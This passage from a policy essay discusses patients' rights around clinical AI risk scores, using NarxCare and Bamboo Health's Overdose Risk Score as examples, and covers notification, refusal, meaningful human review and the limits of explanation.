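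People who want to be told when AI is used may still prefer an accurate system to one that can explain its decisions. Liu and Liu describe two UK citizens' juries of 18 people, each of which deliberated for five days. Both preferred accuracy to explainability in the health-care cases they considered. Unlike most survey respondents, the jurors had time to weigh the trade-off, but 36 people cannot represent the country.

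Little direct evidence exists on how often clinicians tell patients about a tool. The 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage suggests that few patients act even when they receive a formal refusal and instructions for appealing. A patient refused medicine in a consulting room may get neither. Patients may not know that a hospital uses a risk score, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that they are content with it.

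### Refusing AI

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning, not just to be told about it. They give several grounds. Doctors help patients form and act on their own values, and a patient may not want to entrust that role to software. AI systems can be biased and hard to inspect, so a patient may reasonably want to avoid that risk. Patients may also have rational worries about what AI will do to health care and society, much as some people refuse a product because of how its makers behave. This last ground doesn't depend on the tool being inaccurate, so better test results would not remove the right.

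Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, accepts that refusing AI has an ethical basis but argues that the option means little without a clinically reasonable alternative. A woman has a poor choice if declining an AI reading of her mammogram means waiting six months for a human one. NarxCare is even harder to refuse. Minnesota's database records controlled drugs however the patient pays, clinicians must check it in certain circumstances, and most big pharmacy chains use the software. A patient could ask a doctor to read the prescriptions and ignore the NarxCare score, but the doctor would still have seen it.

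Individual refusal does not work either when a tool ranks patients against one another, as in an AI-managed referral queue, because there would be no common order if each patient chose their own ranking method. Yu also allows exceptions for emergencies, where explaining the options could delay treatment.

Hospitals can fairly object to notifying patients about every tool. During a week's admission, a hospital may use a sepsis model, a fall score and an acuity score on a patient, and software to draft her discharge letter. If she were given a notice for each, she would probably sign them without reading them. Doctors have used risk calculators for decades without telling patients about each one, and under professional guidance they are responsible for their decisions whether or not software helped.

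That objection works when a clinician has weighed the tool's output and can defend the decision without it, but not when he gives the score as the reason. Everyone could therefore receive a general statement, with a specific notice when a tool contributes to refusing, delaying or ending care. American credit law has a similar rule. A lender who refuses a loan because of a credit report must tell the applicant which agency supplied it, disclose any credit score used and the main factors behind it, and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. KFF Health News likens Narx Scores to credit scores, a comparison that Bamboo Health rejects for its Overdose Risk Score. But Amirault received far less information than a person refused a credit card in Indiana would have.

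### What a proper review needs

A second clinician who reads the same score and repeats the refusal has barely reviewed the decision. Yu's requirements for meaningful human involvement are much like those in Utah's draft law: enough information, a real opportunity to intervene, and the authority to reverse the result. For a patient like Amirault, the reviewer could be another prescriber at the hospital, available the same day. The reviewer would read the list of prescriptions before looking at the score, ask about the operations, examine the patient and be able to order the medicine. A reviewer who also refused would have to give a reason that did not depend on the score, such as the danger of combining the medicine with a sedative.

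Such a review takes scarce clinical time and will sometimes confirm the refusal, which may well be right. As a first step that takes less time, hospitals could turn Bamboo Health's own warning into a rule that any clinician who refuses a controlled drug must record a reason besides the score. Clinicians could satisfy the rule with a stock phrase, so someone would need to read a sample of the records.

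### Why an explanation may not be enough

Ibrahim and Hudson want an explanation to cover the main clinical features behind an output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for similar patients. They warn that common techniques for explaining complex models only approximate those models, and can be unstable or misrepresent how the models work. The Narx Score avoids that problem because its formula is simple and largely published, but a full explanation would not help Amirault much.

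It could confirm that she had several prescribers and took a high dose for the state. She would agree with both, but she disputes the clinician's inference that somebody with this record should not have opioids before a hip replacement. The Narx Score measures how her prescriptions compare with other people's, so she cannot refute it by showing that she takes her medicine safely. Even a patient who has never had an opioid can get a low narcotics score because she takes sedatives. That score is also correct by Bamboo Health's method, which counts sedatives to alert doctors to the danger of combining them with opioids.

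The Overdose Risk Score is also hard to refute because a high score is consistent with survival. In the training data, about 11% of the people who scored 600 or more had died of an overdose. A patient who has taken opioids for ten years without an overdose may be among the other 89%, so her survival is not evidence against the model. In 2023 Bamboo Health called the score an indicator of the likelihood of an overdose death, but it now says that the score does not predict whether a patient will have one, which makes it even harder for a patient to argue that a prediction was wrong.

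Some faults are visible only across many patients. The first version of the Overdose Risk Score counts buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, towards a patient's opioid dose, so starting treatment may raise the patient's score. *Dosing Discrimination* argues that the inputs probably inflate scores for women, racial minorities, and poor and rural patients with complex conditions. Bamboo Health replies that it does not use race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method. Scores may still be inflated without those inputs, because a rural patient with poor access to care may see whichever doctor is available and so have more prescribers. A single patient can't test either claim with her own record.

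*Automated opioid risk scores* argues on philosophical grounds that these systems wrong patients by discounting what they know. When a clinician trusts a score over a patient's account of her own pain, the patient loses credibility on something she knows better than anyone. The argument is strongest where the score is the only reason for doubt. Patients do sometimes hide other prescriptions, which is why states built databases of them, but a list of a patient's prescriptions would reveal this without a score.

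State programmes are better placed than patients to find out whether the scores are wrong. They hold the prescription records and could match them with death certificates. Independent researchers could then compare error rates for surgical patients, people in addiction treatment and people in rural areas. If the results were published, a patient could use them to argue that the score is unreliable for people like her, and a clinician could cite them as a reason to set it aside.
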